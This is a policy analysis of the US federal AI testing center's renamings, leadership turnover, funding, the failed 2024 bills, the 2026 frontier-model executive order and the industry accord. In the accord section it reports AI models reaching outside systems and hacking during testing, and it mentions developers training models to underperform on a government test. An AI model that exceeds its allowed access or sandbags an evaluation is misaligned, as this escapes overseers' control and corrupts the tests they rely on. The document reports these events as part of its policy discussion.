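Lutnick announced the first renaming in June 2025. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stayed inside NIST. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported the reaction of Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carson saw the "core mission" continuing under a new name, with a focus on security vulnerabilities and on risks from both American and foreign models. He also wanted lawmakers to give the center enough resources and authority, which may have given him a reason to stress continuity. Lutnick did add one job to the original mission, guarding American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

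In its 2023 invitation to join the consortium, NIST said it wanted the group to find techniques and metrics "to promote development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". In May 2026, NIST (2026) dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's title and reissued the invitation. It kept much of the original sentence but removed "responsible" and "safe and trustworthy", so that the sentence ended "to promote the development and use of AI".

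NIST also replaced its citation of Executive Order 14110 with citations of Executive Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan. It still relied on the same statute, since the 2020 act named in the new notice contains section 278h-1. Because that section permits a great deal and requires little, two administrations with different aims could both rely on it.

The consortium's more than 280 member organizations did not have to reapply but did have to sign amendments accepting the changes, according to NIST (2026). The agency also said it was restarting a chemical and biological security task group from the earlier consortium. So catastrophic risk remained a subject of work after the word "safety" was dropped. Work on weapons and cyberattacks has survived better than the parts of the 2023 plan that dealt with AI's wider effects on society.

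### The director's post in 2026

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. Burns started on a Monday and had left by Thursday. The White House forced the departure, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned that Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter fight with the administration.

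Commerce gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall instead. A Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve.

The two accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had taken up the job. On either account, the decision required no legal reason. Congress did not create the post, so it has no fixed term, no required qualifications and no protection against dismissal.

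Fall, who had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST, the center's parent agency, on June 30, took over as acting head and was still running both more than three months later. The center had no permanent leader as of November 8, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story.

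### The end of published evaluations

The institute used to publish some of its results. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart released joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025, as CAISI, it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones.

Then the reports stopped. In August 2026, Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. A testing body can have good reasons to withhold some findings, since details of how a model helps with a cyberattack might help an attacker. That would explain omitted details or delayed reports better than a complete halt.

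Section 278h-1 does not require NIST to publish test results, so the center published its reports voluntarily and could stop. But a provision dating from 1988 requires NIST's director to keep the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee "fully and currently informed" about everything the agency does. This duty, which no president can revoke, covers the center as long as it is part of NIST. However, the duty is very general, and a private briefing would probably satisfy it.

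### Ten million dollars a year

The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has, according to the same Associated Press story. This funding does not give it any legal duties.

Section 278h-1 authorized appropriations for all the AI work it covers. The amount rose from $64 million in fiscal year 2021 to $93.7 million in fiscal year 2025, and the section gives no figure for later years. Since October 2025, even NIST's general AI program has had no current authorization of appropriations under that section, though Congress can still fund it.

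The Senate's spending plans for fiscal year 2027 were still unfinished in November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), in a version dated November 12, is marked as a draft for the committee and its staff. The opening summary of the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses general support for research at NIST and two other science agencies in AI, quantum information science, weather and climate. An explanatory statement guides agencies on how to spend their money but is not a statute, so even a line in it naming the center would be a weaker foundation than a line in the spending bill.

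In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House committee that the center would benefit from additional resources, as FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the center into law, said it probably needs close to $100 million a year.

### Reporting to the White House

The second renaming came in autumn 2026, when CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's main web page on AI, had its new title by September 30, 2026, but still linked to an "AI Risk Management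 Framework". This renaming looks like a change of vocabulary, whereas Lutnick's came with a new mission.

The more important change that autumn may have been in the chain of command. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, and described ongoing conversations. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The evidence is therefore thin, and the arrangement may have changed since.

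Critics of the move worry that the White House could politicize judgments on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that the center might soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the hope is for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make such policy. The worry has some basis if the Washington Post is right that the White House had already removed Burns as director over a previous employer. The halt in publication makes the problem worse because outsiders can no longer compare the testers' findings with what the administration says about a model.

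Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. Greater prominence is plausible, because a small team inside a measurement agency has little leverage over the Pentagon or the NSA, and other departments would find it harder to ignore a request backed by the White House. More money seems less likely. Kratsios spoke in favor of more resources in January, but ten months later the center's funding was still $10 million, and any large increase would need approval from Congress.

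Both readings can overstate how independent the center used to be. NIST's director answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president, and Biden's memorandum had required the institute to report to the White House. But Biden put that requirement in writing and specified the report's contents, a yearly deadline and the official who would receive it. An informal arrangement need not leave any record, so if the center warned someone at the White House about a dangerous model and nothing happened, it might be impossible to establish afterward who had heard the warning.

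## The 2024 bills to put the institute into law

In 2024, committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills that would have required NIST to run an AI institute, whoever was president. Neither reached a vote of the full Senate or House, and both expired when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, seventeen days before Trump took office.

### The Senate bill

Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) on April 18, 2024, with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists nine sponsors by December: four Democrats, four Republicans and an independent. The sponsors included Chuck Schumer, the majority leader.

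The committee rewrote the bill before approving it, and the result appears in U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). NIST's director "shall establish" an Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute within 90 days. Its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems, and it "shall carry out" functions that include:

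- assessing AI systems, using public information or whatever companies volunteer
- supporting red-teaming and sharing methods with allies
- publishing tools that help developers protect the systems they train models on
- setting up "blue teams", which look for weaknesses in a system's security and help to fix them
- developing ways to detect and label AI-generated content
- cataloging methods of measuring AI and testing whether they work
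- coordinating with similar institutes abroad

The bill set no end date for the institute and authorized no specific sum for it. It also doubled the number of technical experts NIST could hire outside the normal process, from 15 to 30.

The word "shall" made the duty mandatory, but the institute only had to support red-teaming. The bill did not say how many models it had to test, or how often, so an institute that helped with one test a year would arguably have complied.

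The committee had also made the institute weaker than the one Cantwell and Young first proposed. Their original text included research into model safety and "regular benchmarking and capability evaluations", and it gave the institute its own director, who would report to the head of NIST. The committee removed all of this from the section creating the institute, and the word "safety" appears only in names in the approved version of that section.

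The bill addressed catastrophic risk mostly through a separate testing program. It would require the head of NIST and the secretary of energy to establish the program jointly and to prioritize security vulnerabilities, including those related to autonomous cyberattacks and to chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It would allow them to run the tests on the national laboratories' computers. Developers could test their models voluntarily. The program, unlike the institute, would end after seven years.

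Cantwell and Young had wanted the institute's director to run the voluntary model tests. The committee gave that job to the two officials jointly, so either could have blamed the other if the testing fell behind.

### The House bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Ted Lieu (D-CA) introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) on September 9, 2024. Their original co-sponsors were Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee.

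Under the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* as introduced (U.S. Congress, 2024), NIST's head "shall establish" a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". NIST would not have to open the center if Congress provided no money for it.

The center's activities "may include" evaluating what AI systems can do, researching how to measure their safety and advising other agencies. (The bill seems to be missing a few words in that sentence.) Under a separate, mandatory list, NIST's head "shall" support research on AI risks and assess scenarios in which someone could deploy AI systems in ways that endanger economic or national security. The bill therefore required NIST to assess how AI might cause serious harm but let the center decide whether to evaluate any models.

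The bill authorized $10 million for fiscal year 2025 and set no specific amount for later years. The center would close after six years unless Congress renewed it.

### No duty on developers

Neither bill required AI companies to do anything or gave NIST's director new enforcement power. The Senate bill relied on information that companies volunteered. The House bill stated that nothing in it required a company to share data, and it barred federal, state and local agencies from regulating a company on the basis of information it had given the center.

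The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) found no private-sector mandates in the version the House committee approved.

On the day the Senate committee approved S. 4178, it also approved a bill with duties for companies, S. 3312, from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. According to the Congressional Budget Office (2024), S. 3312 would have required organizations that use AI in critical settings to certify that they met new testing standards, with fines for violations. But it regulated high-stakes uses of AI and would not have replaced the reports on frontier training runs.

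### Who supported the bills and who objected

On October 21, 2024, 66 companies, universities and nonprofits asked the leaders of both chambers to pass a final version before the end of the year. The technology trade association ITI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation led the letter (ITI and ARI, 2024). The signers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as groups that worry about catastrophic risk, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Of the five companies that now have testing agreements with the institute, only xAI did not sign.

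The signatories, who supported the bills, wanted an institute focused on research and on "pre-deployment testing and evaluation" of AI systems. This went somewhat further than the bills, since neither specifically mentioned testing before release.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the authorization "an easy, bipartisan step forward" in the group's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. So many companies probably agreed partly because a voluntary institute offered them shared testing methods and a single office to deal with, without regulating them.

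The main opponent was Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. His opening statement, in the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, described regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who oversee it. He argued that large AI companies exaggerate dangers that are "all theoretical," place former employees in government, and then applaud new rules that burden their smaller competitors while China catches up. He wanted narrow laws against specific harms, such as his own bill on sexual deepfakes.

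Cruz told the committee that S. 4178 would write into law "a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials" and people from big tech, according to MeriTalk. He also objected that Biden had put NIST in charge of guiding the standards that agencies would use to regulate AI.

The capture argument is weak against these two bills. An institute without power over companies can't keep competitors out of the market, and the October signatories included EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which promote openly shared models. Voluntary testing was also a low-burden way to check whether the dangers were only theoretical. Cruz's point about standards is stronger, because a regulator or a large customer can later require a standard that began as voluntary.

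In the House, members disagreed about the bill's funding and the institute's new name. Lofgren, a co-sponsor, said the bill "significantly underfunds" the work, according to DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024). She was also disappointed by the new name, which she thought would cause confusion at home and abroad. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, pointed out that Canada and Britain were spending far more on their institutes. She offered an amendment to delete the $10 million figure, then withdrew it. Lucas replied that the sum matched the institute's current funding and that he did not want to "hand over a blank check".

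### Why neither bill passed

The best-documented cause is lack of time. In May 2024, the Senate committee pulled S. 4178 from a *markup*, a session where a committee amends and votes on bills (DLA Piper, *Major AI legislation advances in Senate*, 2024). Policy disputes and scheduling conflicts delayed the markup several times (Axios, *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI*, 2024). The committee approved the bill by voice vote on July 31, just before the August recess in an election year (Senate Commerce Committee, *Executive Session*, 2024). The law firm Mintz already thought passage unlikely (*Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills*, 2024). The committee did not formally report the bill to the full Senate until December 18, twenty weeks after the vote.

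The House bill was introduced even later, on September 9. The Science Committee approved it by voice vote on September 11, and AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* lists no action after that.

Still, a shortage of time can't be the whole explanation, because Schumer, a sponsor, was majority leader and largely decided what the Senate spent its time on. The Senate can pass a bill in minutes if no senator objects, but a determined opponent can make it take days. Cruz opposed the bill publicly, so its supporters could not count on the quick route. Any claim that he or anyone else blocked the bill after it left committee is conjecture, though. The committee approved it by voice vote, which records no names, so we can't tell from the vote how many senators shared his view.

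His amendments are better documented. He filed dozens, including one to replace the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on regulations from Biden's AI order and similar documents, and another to remove the institute. The committee rejected most of them, largely along party lines.

But at least one Cruz amendment succeeded and became section 304 of the bill. It would have required the president, within seven days of the bill becoming law, to forbid agencies to promote certain ideas about race and sex, including the idea that developers should design AI in an "equitable way" to prevent unequal effects on protected groups. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, counted several successful Cruz amendments. Another section of the final bill would have required yearly audits of outside fellows working on AI in government, which fits his complaint about companies placing people in government.

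If Biden had signed the bill in late December, he would have had to issue that directive against parts of his own AI order. Section 304 may therefore have made some Democrats less enthusiastic about the bill, though no senator is on record as abandoning it for that reason.

Supporters' last hope was to attach the text to a bill that Congress had to pass. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Schumer were working on a package of AI measures to attach this way. On December 7, lawmakers released the final text of the annual defense bill, which had few AI provisions, and the leaders' deal "didn't materialize", according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024), which gave no reason. The defense bill did create an AI security center inside the NSA.

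The election is the explanation with the least evidence. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, which appeared after the election, found members of both parties optimistic about making the institute permanent, with Republicans the most optimistic. Republicans did have a reason to wait and write their own bill, because they were about to control the White House and both chambers. The result may also have weakened the Democrats' bargaining position in the final talks, but no public evidence shows that it ended the talks.

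### What passage would have changed in January 2025

Much of the campaign for the bills was based on the assumption that the institute might not outlast Biden's order. In August 2024, MeriTalk wrote that it was in some doubt whether the institute would exist beyond that year unless Congress acted. This led to a common claim that passing the bills would have protected federal oversight of frontier AI when Trump returned.

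The table compares what each bill would have protected, if Biden had signed it in late December 2024, with what happened without either.

| Part of federal oversight | With S. 4178 | With H.R. 9497 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office | Required, with no end date | Required until late 2030, if funded | Stayed open by the commerce secretary's choice |
| Its name | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Changed in 2025 and again in 2026 |
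| Its functions | Seven it "shall" carry out | Activities it "may" include, and five requirements NIST's head "shall" meet | The secretary decided |
| Authorized funding | No set amount | $10 million for one year | No authorization of its own; $10 million a year in 2026 |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Yearly report to the president on test results | None | None | Biden's requirement lapsed in June 2026 |
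| Developers' reports on training runs | None | None | The duty ended on January 20, 2025 |

The claim is mostly wrong for January 2025. The institute did not depend on Biden's order and survived without a statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had led the campaign for a statute, noted this at the time in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*

The reporting duty would have ended on the same day even if either bill had become law, because neither bill contained it. The House bill also provided that nothing in it would change any existing rule about reporting to the government.

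Passing a bill in 2024 would still have been useful as insurance, because nobody knew what the next commerce secretary would do. If S. 4178 had been in force in June 2025, Lutnick would have needed an act of Congress to change the institute's legal name. He could have given it new tasks, since the bill's list of functions was open-ended, but he could not lawfully have dropped the listed ones. For example, NIST would have had to keep working on detecting and labeling AI-generated content.

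Several of the institute's troubles in 2026 could just as easily have happened if either bill had become law. Neither bill gave the head of the institute a fixed term or protection from dismissal. The House bill made NIST's head, "or appropriate designee", the director. Neither bill required the institute to publish its evaluations. The Senate bill's yearly report to Congress would have covered consortium members' contributions, and the House bill's would have covered the center's budget and goals.

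The House bill did include one useful safeguard. It would have required NIST to give staff, outside researchers and the public a confidential and anonymous way to report breaches of its scientific-integrity rules. Employees who thought the White House was shaping their findings could have reported it this way.

The Senate bill might even have made it harder for warnings to reach anyone who could act on them. Only the institute and the company could see material the company had provided and marked confidential, while other agencies could receive "aggregated, deidentified information". Companies would probably have shared more on those terms. But if the material showed that a particular model could help build a biological weapon, the institute might have been unable to give the evidence to the Pentagon or the White House. The restriction might not have covered results from the institute's own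 tests, since a company would not have "provided" those, but the bill left this unclear.

By early 2026, the Trump administration also supported the idea of a statute. Kratsios told Obernolte's committee that writing the center into law was an "important part of the larger AI agenda", according to MeriTalk. Cantwell and Young introduced a new version of their bill on February 26.

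## The voluntary frontier AI order of June 2026 and the September accord

The institute still had no statute of its own when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had revoked Biden's executive order on AI more than sixteen months earlier, and he now used an executive order himself to give federal agencies a new role in examining the most advanced models. In it, he takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden years, but the Congressional Research Service found that some of the order's tasks were similar to those in Biden's.

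The immediate worry was hacking. Anthropic's model Mythos first alarmed the government because it was so good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic kept it from the public for the same reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). An early draft of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model. The White House withdrew that draft on May 21, and the version Trump signed twelve days later allows up to 30 days.

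### How a model would go through the process

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invokes the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". It names no statute that would let an agency demand anything from an AI developer. Biden's reporting duty had relied on the Defense Production Act for that authority.

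In Section 3, which deals with frontier models, Trump gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security until August 1 to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The Pentagon acts through the NSA, and Homeland Security acts through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks.

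A model whose cyber capabilities reach a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA has the final say on which models qualify. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement.

For a company that takes part, the order describes roughly this sequence:

1. While developing a model, the company can ask the government whether the model counts as covered.
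2. If it does, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
3. The company and the government choose those partners together. Early access gives them a chance to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.
4. The company releases the model to the public when it chooses, since the order sets no conditions for that step.

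In the order, the 30 days are a maximum, and they come before a model's release to the partners. News reports, including SiliconANGLE's, have described them as a period before public release. A company that gave the government two days would be within the order's terms, though the framework may call for more. If a company gave the full 30 days and then released the model only to the partners for two months, the government could have known about it for three months before the public got it. The order does not specify how to count the days for a company that releases a model to everyone at once.

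The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. Biden's definition also included helping with biological and nuclear weapons and evading human control. The best general models tend to be good at many things, so most models with dangerous biological knowledge would probably be covered anyway. But a specialized biology model that can't hack could be very dangerous and still fall outside the order.

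NIST has a minor role. The three departments must consult it, through the commerce secretary, when they design the test and the framework, but the order does not list it among those the NSA director consults about the threshold. The order also does not mention the testing institute inside NIST, which had signed agreements with three more companies four weeks earlier. A company could therefore give the same model to two sets of federal testers, and the order does not specify how they would divide the work.

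The last clause of section 3 says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models. This stops agencies from citing section 3 as authority for such a requirement, but does not stop them from using other powers they have. Within two weeks of the signing, the administration imposed export controls on Fable, the public version of Mythos, because it feared that foreign adversaries would use the model against American companies and infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service describes the administration as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a frontier model.

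### What the order requires of agencies

Trump did impose firm duties on the government itself, most of them due by July 2:

- CISA had to issue binding operational directives, which are compulsory instructions to civilian agencies about the security of their networks. It also had to make security tools easier to get for states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, those tools could include covered frontier models.
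- The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, who join voluntarily. It coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms that they are real, and helps decide which ones to fix first.
- The White House budget office had to look for existing grant money that could go to developers of AI tools for finding flaws.

The attorney general also has to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under criminal laws that already existed.

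The clearinghouse could be useful even if no company shares an unreleased model. If AI tools find software flaws faster than people can repair them, someone has to decide which to fix first. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funds for the clearinghouse.

Outsiders also cannot hold agencies to these duties in court. The order ends with a standard clause stating that it creates no right enforceable against the United States. If the Treasury had missed its deadline, only the president could have done much about it directly, though Congress could have held hearings or withheld funding.

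The frontier testing has the same gap. The order does not specify what the NSA director, or anyone else, should do if a test shows that a model is too dangerous to release. Congress could at least ask the director why a particular model did or did not count as covered, which is an improvement on having no named official.

### The unpublished framework

Officials spent July negotiating with companies over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Late that month, it was still unclear how the reviews would work, what would count as a frontier model, and whether the scheme was really voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026).

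On August 3 the White House announced that it had completed the framework by the deadline. It would not disclose the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and officials planned to meet company representatives the next day. CBS News reported that the text was still unpublished on September 10.

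The government has good reason to classify the test. If it were published, a developer could train a model to do badly on it and so avoid review, and a foreign government could learn which hacking skills American officials worry about most. But this doesn't justify withholding the framework, which Constantin reports is not classified. The order describes the framework as a set of procedures for asking about a model, sharing it and choosing partners. Officials could presumably publish most of these procedures without revealing the test.

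The secrecy also makes participation hard to judge. A company that reviews a draft does not commit itself to handing over a model. It could take part for one model and decline for the next without the public knowing. Outsiders who don't know the threshold also can't tell which models the government should have seen. Biden's order published its threshold, so researchers could estimate which companies had crossed it.

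### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing. Anthropic reported four cases. In the first three, the company had told its model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when the model was actually connected.

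The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the institute, was not among them. The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of protection:

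- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether problems get fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them

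The accord is broader than the June order in some ways. It covers biological and chemical risks as well as cyberattacks, and monitoring starts during training, when a model can already cause an accident. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, sends findings to a federal agency. The accord also leaves the companies to develop safety standards at regular meetings, so auditors had no common standard to work from when it was signed.

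Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. He also compared it to "a constitution" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Unlike a constitution, which normally creates institutions that can enforce it, the accord creates no regulatory requirements and relies on each company to carry it out.

The pledge may still have some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it might treat a broken public promise about safety as deception. But that power comes from a statute, and the accord's general wording would make a violation hard to prove.

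The signers and the administration seem to disagree about what should follow the accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments* quotes the accord as saying that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing frontier development, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

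Self-policing may not be enough. According to Basu's summary of a New York Times report from the day of the signing, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the people raising concerns might have helped, but under the accord the company still appoints the committee and decides what to do with its advice.

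### "Super intelligence" in federal usage

Also on September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). He told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits. The order applies the new term to AI in general, whereas researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields.

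A president can choose the words that departments use but cannot edit a statute. The order therefore gives the new term, for now, the definition of artificial intelligence already in Title 15 of the US Code, according to Open Magazine. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose an updated definition to Congress.

A new definition of artificial intelligence from Congress could matter more than the change of name. The NIST provision on AI standards, for example, covers whatever the law defines as artificial intelligence, so a new definition could shrink or extend the agency's duties even if the provision itself stayed the same.

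### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, in a post on his social network Truth Social, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. It will also handle the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and infrastructure operators. Open Magazine lists four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
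- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency

The Jerusalem Post describes Clayton as the head of the force. The four report to Trump and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

The newspaper's account mentions no executive order or statute behind the force. The force appears to depend on the president's ordinary authority to tell officials to work together. A social media post cannot give the group power over companies, but members can use the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's agency can investigate a company, for example, and Clayton can ask intelligence agencies what they know about a model. If Trump loses interest, he can disband the force as easily as he created it, or stop calling meetings.

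The force overlaps awkwardly with the June order because the people who coordinate AI policy are mostly different from those who test models or designed the framework. Of the force's four leaders, only Kupor runs an agency with a task in that order, which is to expand a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists. The NSA director, the national cyber director and the commerce secretary are not among the leaders. If the two groups disagreed about a dangerous model, Trump or Wiles would presumably have to decide, but neither has a written duty to do so.

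### Comparison with the 2023 order

The table compares Biden's reporting duty with the two arrangements that Trump made in 2026.

| | Section 4.2 of the 2023 order | Section 3 of the 2026 order | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | The president's authority over agencies | None; a public pledge |
| Whom it binds | The commerce secretary and, through surveys, companies | Three departments, but no company | Nobody by law |
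| Main dangers covered | Biological, nuclear and cyber threats; loss of human control | Cyber threats | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and test results | Access to covered models, if companies agree | No required reports |
| Who can end it | Any president | Any president; companies can also decline | Any company, for itself |

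Biden's approach reached more companies and started earlier, while a company was still planning its training run. Trump's framework could give the government better evidence about the models developers share, because officials can test a model themselves instead of reading a company's account of its tests. Government testers may also know classified hacking techniques that the company doesn't. But the framework gives the government no evidence about a model that its developer declines to share.

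Any later president could revoke Executive Order 14409 as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's order, and the next term begins on January 20, 2029. The testing could also end much sooner if the NSA director raised the threshold until no model reached it. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders might never notice, whereas the date Biden's reporting duty ended was public.

### Arguments for and against a voluntary system

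*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The first practical argument for this approach is speed. Agencies finished the framework in about 60 days. In 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee took more than three months just to approve a bill on a voluntary institute. The Commerce Department had not finished its reporting rule almost fifteen months after Biden's order.

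A voluntary system is also easier to adjust. The NSA can revise its test whenever models gain new capabilities, without waiting for public comments or a vote.

Companies may also be more open with officials who can't punish them. The institute's voluntary agreements, which outlasted the mandatory reports, support this argument. A future president may have less reason to revoke an arrangement that the industry accepts, although one who wanted stronger oversight might replace it.

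Speed and flexibility are good reasons to keep technical details out of a statute, but they don't show that participation should be voluntary. Congress could require developers to submit models for testing and still let the NSA director set the threshold. Openness is a more relevant argument for voluntary participation, because a company that has to hand over a model can do so grudgingly, and its engineers often know best where to look for problems.

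The main objection, as with the institute's agreements, is that a company can refuse when testing matters most. A developer in a close race might not want to wait 30 days, especially if it suspects that the tests will go badly. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also points out that keeping sensitive details about many models together in federal systems would create an attractive target for attackers. A mandatory system would also carry that risk, which would probably be greater because more companies would take part.

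Others doubt that the system is voluntary. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* called the developers "voluntold". The administration restricted Fable soon after the order and later told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE, so a company deciding whether to share its next model would have to consider what might happen if it refused.

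This pressure partly answers the objection about refusals, because few companies would want to provoke the government. But it also weakens the argument that companies will be open with officials who can't punish them. A company that cooperates out of fear has reason to limit what it reveals, and without published terms it can't be sure how much cooperation is enough. The pressure also depends on powers outside the June order. The administration could restrict Fable because Congress had passed export control laws, and without them a company could refuse with much less to fear.

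## AI duties and powers that did rest on statute

Several statutes, including export control law, cover AI or the kinds of disaster people fear from it. They are a rough test of whether the problem with federal AI duties has been the lack of an act of Congress. The five cases here all rested on statute when Trump returned to office in January 2025, and they fared very differently.

### Guidance on how agencies use AI

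The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the director of the White House budget office to issue a memorandum on how federal agencies should buy and use AI. The memorandum had to recommend ways to remove barriers to adoption and identify good practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects. Each agency then had to publish a plan for following the memorandum, which the director had to update every two years for ten years. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 also required agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses.

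The director had 270 days, until September 2021, to issue the memorandum, but M-24-10 came out two and a half years late, on March 28, 2024. Executive Order 14110 had set its own deadline of 150 days after Biden signed it, and the memorandum came out on exactly that day. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) cites both statutes and the order. Although Congress had created the duty, the order seems to have prompted the memorandum.

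M-24-10 required agencies to name a chief AI officer, publish their inventories and identify which uses could affect people's safety or rights, according to Mintz's *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Those uses had to meet minimum standards.

M-24-10 stayed in force for ten weeks after Biden's order was revoked, because the revocation did not extend to agency actions, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out. The budget office replaced the memo with M-25-21 on April 3, 2025, because Executive Order 14179 had told the office's director to bring it into line with the new policy of AI dominance (Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025)).

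| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer and public inventory | Required | Required |
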